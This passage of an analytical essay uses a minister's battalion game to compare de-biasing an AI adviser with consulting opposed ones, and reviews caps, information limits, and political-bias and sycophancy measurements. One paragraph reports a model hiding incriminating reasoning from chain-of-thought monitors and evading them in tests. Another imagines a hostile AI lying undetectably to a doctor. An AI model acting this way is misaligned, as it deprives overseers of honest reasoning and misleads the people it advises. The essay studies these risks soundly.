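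Uncertainty about the hawk's bias also makes consulting the pair less useful, and it can make the training harmful. Suppose the hawk used to want exactly one battalion too many. After training, he is equally likely to want one too many or to be unbiased, and the dove knows which but the minister doesn't. If the hawk decides, the minister's loss falls by half, from 0.0069 to 0.0035.

A second speaker with a known bias is better than one with a smaller bias that nobody has measured. If the hawk speaks after the dove, the minister has to go on assuming that his bias is one battalion, the largest she thinks plausible, so she believes him only if his number exceeds the dove's by at least two. Suppose the border needs five battalions, the hawk is now unbiased and the dove says "four". The hawk can let that stand or raise the force to six. Both are one battalion from the right number, so he may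 as well say nothing, and the dove gets her four. If the minister keeps taking the dove's word, her loss rises from 0.0004 to 0.0035. The training therefore makes her loss about nine times as large when the hawk is there to check the dove, although it halves the loss when he decides.

The minister can protect herself against a deciding hawk with a cap, and Bergemann and colleagues work out the best one. For an agent that never wants too little, it is

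cap = 1 − √(m² + σ²),

as long as no possible bias exceeds the cap itself. If the hawk's bias is known to be one battalion, the cap is eleven. If it is equally likely to be zero or one, the cap is about 11.3, the same as for a known bias of 0.71 battalions. Average bias and uncertainty are therefore interchangeable when she sets the cap.

The hawk's average bias and the uncertainty about it affect her loss differently. When the average bias is small, the cap is loose and prevents little of the harm from an unexpectedly strong bias, so resolving the uncertainty helps her a good deal. Reducing either one makes it more worthwhile to reduce the other. When the average bias is above about four battalions, however, a little more uncertainty lowers her loss, because the tight cap restrains the hawk if he is more biased than average, and she still gains if he is less biased.

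Bergemann and colleagues illustrate the consequences for training with a hypothetical method whose results become less predictable the longer it continues. On the minister's scale, the agent starts with a known bias of 4.3 battalions and ends with an average bias of 3.1 and an uncertainty of 3.1. If the agent has full discretion, training should stop about 53 per cent of the way through. By their formula, the expected loss there is 0.106, compared with 0.130 at the start and 0.135 at the end, so completing the training is worse than not starting it. With the best cap at every stage, the developer should continue to about 82 per cent, and the loss falls from 0.067 to 0.054. Without the cap, the minister would do better to ignore this agent and send six battalions, for a loss of 0.083.

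Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2025) limits an AI's influence in a different way, by restricting what it sees. A doctor knows that a risky treatment helps 40 per cent of patients, but not which ones. Treating a patient who needs it scores 1, and treating one who doesn't scores −1. She can give the AI one more fact about each patient, which splits them into groups containing 40 and 60 per cent of all patients, and ask how it relates to the need for treatment. An aligned AI may be able to identify exactly the right patients, for an average score of 0.4. A hostile one can say that two thirds of the larger group need treatment when none do. She can't detect the lie, because two thirds of 60 per cent is the 40 per cent she expects, so she treats that group and scores −0.6 on average. Treating nobody scores 0, so if these were the only two possibilities, she should trust the AI only if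 it is more than 60 per cent likely to be aligned.

Her other option is to give the AI less information. If 25 per cent of patients need treatment and the extra fact identifies only 1 per cent of them, the AI can cause at most that 1 per cent to be treated wrongly. This requires no more training and no second expert, but she gives up nearly everything an aligned AI could have told her.

A model's average behaviour can improve while doubt about it grows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was also better at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and less likely to include incriminating information there. Monitors read that reasoning to detect misaligned behaviour,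 so leaving such information out makes the remaining failures harder to find. The evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing increased uncertainty after incidents involving its models in cybersecurity evaluations. Mythos 5.1 had behaved better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's automated audit, though slightly worse than Opus 5. Neither company measures anything like b, so these cases fit the trade-off between average bias and uncertainty only loosely.

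### Measured reductions in political slant

Developers have measured political slant more carefully than most biases. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles each. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1 for faults such as one-sided coverage or opinions presented as the model's own. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3.

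The models stayed close to neutral on calm questions but still showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, and charged liberal questions affected them more than charged conservative ones. OpenAI estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias, largely because people seldom ask slanted political questions. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor measure of bias in those where a user would want a second adviser.

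Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) checks whether a model handles requests from opposing sides with equal depth and quality. Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 94 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 97 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. By this measure, several developers had little political bias left to correct in their models.

Models did much worse on a stricter test in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which asked them to praise or attack 50 matched pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. When asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 gave a sweeping critique, but it refused to make the same attack on Islam and offered narrower criticisms instead. The paper's sentiment consistency score measures whether the tone and framing are the same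 for both sides. GPT-5.5 scored 38 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41 per cent, although both scored about 90 per cent for even-handedness on Anthropic's test questions.

Their other score, helpfulness consistency, measures how fully the model does what each request asks. They needed both scores because a model trained only for an even tone learns to hedge and refuse, while one trained only for helpfulness adopts whatever slant the question invites. Hedging removes the slant by removing the information, much as a minister who always sends six battalions is right on average but still has a loss of 0.083.

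Rewriting a model's standing instructions is the easiest way to de-bias it. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small prompt change made many models more neutral and more trusted. Phan and colleagues tested the political balance instructions that Anthropic gives Claude Opus 4.7 on its website. Sentiment consistency rose from 39 to 51 per cent and helpfulness consistency fell from 64 to 52, so the average hardly changed. Users may trust a more cautious model more, but they learn less from it.

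Training did better. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on about 1,000 prompts, half for each score, and both scores rose above those of every leading model they tested. The model also improved on tests that the training had not targeted, including one of how it trades off the lives of different groups. Before training, the value it placed on people of other political orientations typically differed from the value it placed on moderates by a factor of about 28. Training reduced that factor to about five.

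The measurement closest to b came from asking the model to choose between pairs drawn from 136 American policy proposals. Phan and colleagues placed its choices on an axis where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. Training moved the model's position from −8.1 to −5.0, although the method targets slanted treatment and not the model's own preferences.

The best available figure for reducing sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) is second-hand. *R0057/2026-04-01/C018 — Assessment* (2026), a summary of company announcements, cites a drop of 70 to 85 per cent from Claude Opus 4.1 to the Claude 4.5 models, by Anthropic's own measure.

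The table converts these results into the same kind of ratio as the matching cuts. For the percentage scores, it compares how far the model was from 100 per cent before and after training.

| Measure | Change | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| Political bias score, GPT-5 models against predecessors (OpenAI) | 30% lower | 1.4-fold |
| Policy preferences, distance from zero (Phan and colleagues) | 8.1 to 5.0 | 1.6-fold |
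| Shortfall in sentiment consistency (Phan and colleagues) | 79% to 39% | 2.1-fold |
| Sycophancy, Claude 4.5 models against Opus 4.1 (*R0057/2026-04-01/C018 — Assessment*) | 70–85% lower | 3.3- to 6.7-fold |
| Shortfall in even-handedness (Phan and colleagues) | 18% to 2% | 9-fold |
| Shortfall in helpfulness consistency (Phan and colleagues) | 48% to 5% | 10-fold |

These ratios are only a rough guide, because a grader's score is not a distance between two actions, and halving it need not halve b. If the expert makes the decision, ordinary training seems able to match a pair that sometimes fails, but matching a pair that works perfectly would take one of the better results in the table. No result in the table comes close to the 72-fold cut that a strategic expert who only advises would need.

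The policy axis also allows a direct comparison between de-biasing a model and adding an opposed one. Grok 4.3 was the only model above zero, at +3.0. A position on the axis is a weighted sum of a model's preferences, so a user who gave equal weight to two models' preferences would land halfway between them. The midpoint between Grok 4.3 and Qwen3-14B before training is about −2.6, which is closer to zero than the −5.0 that Qwen3-14B reached through training alone. With the trained Qwen3-14B, the midpoint is −1.0. But zero is not necessarily what any user wants, and two models whose averages are on opposite sides of it may still lean the same way on a particular policy.

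Phan and colleagues use opposed experts in the training itself. For each topic, another model wrote one answer with a covert left-wing slant and one with a covert right-wing slant. A judge placed the trained model's answer between the two, and the reward was highest at the midpoint. The judge also scored how helpful the answer was, and the training multiplied the two rewards, so a balanced but useless answer received little or no reward. Because the opposed pair is used only during training, users don't have to consult both sides every time.

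This way of using a pair has the same weakness as averaging two advisers. If the left-wing answer leans one unit to the left and the right-wing answer two units to the right, the midpoint is half a unit to the right, and the training will treat that as neutral. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the model would inherit any such imbalance. They checked slanted answers from several leading models before choosing Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the answers, but they have not tried examples written and labelled by people.
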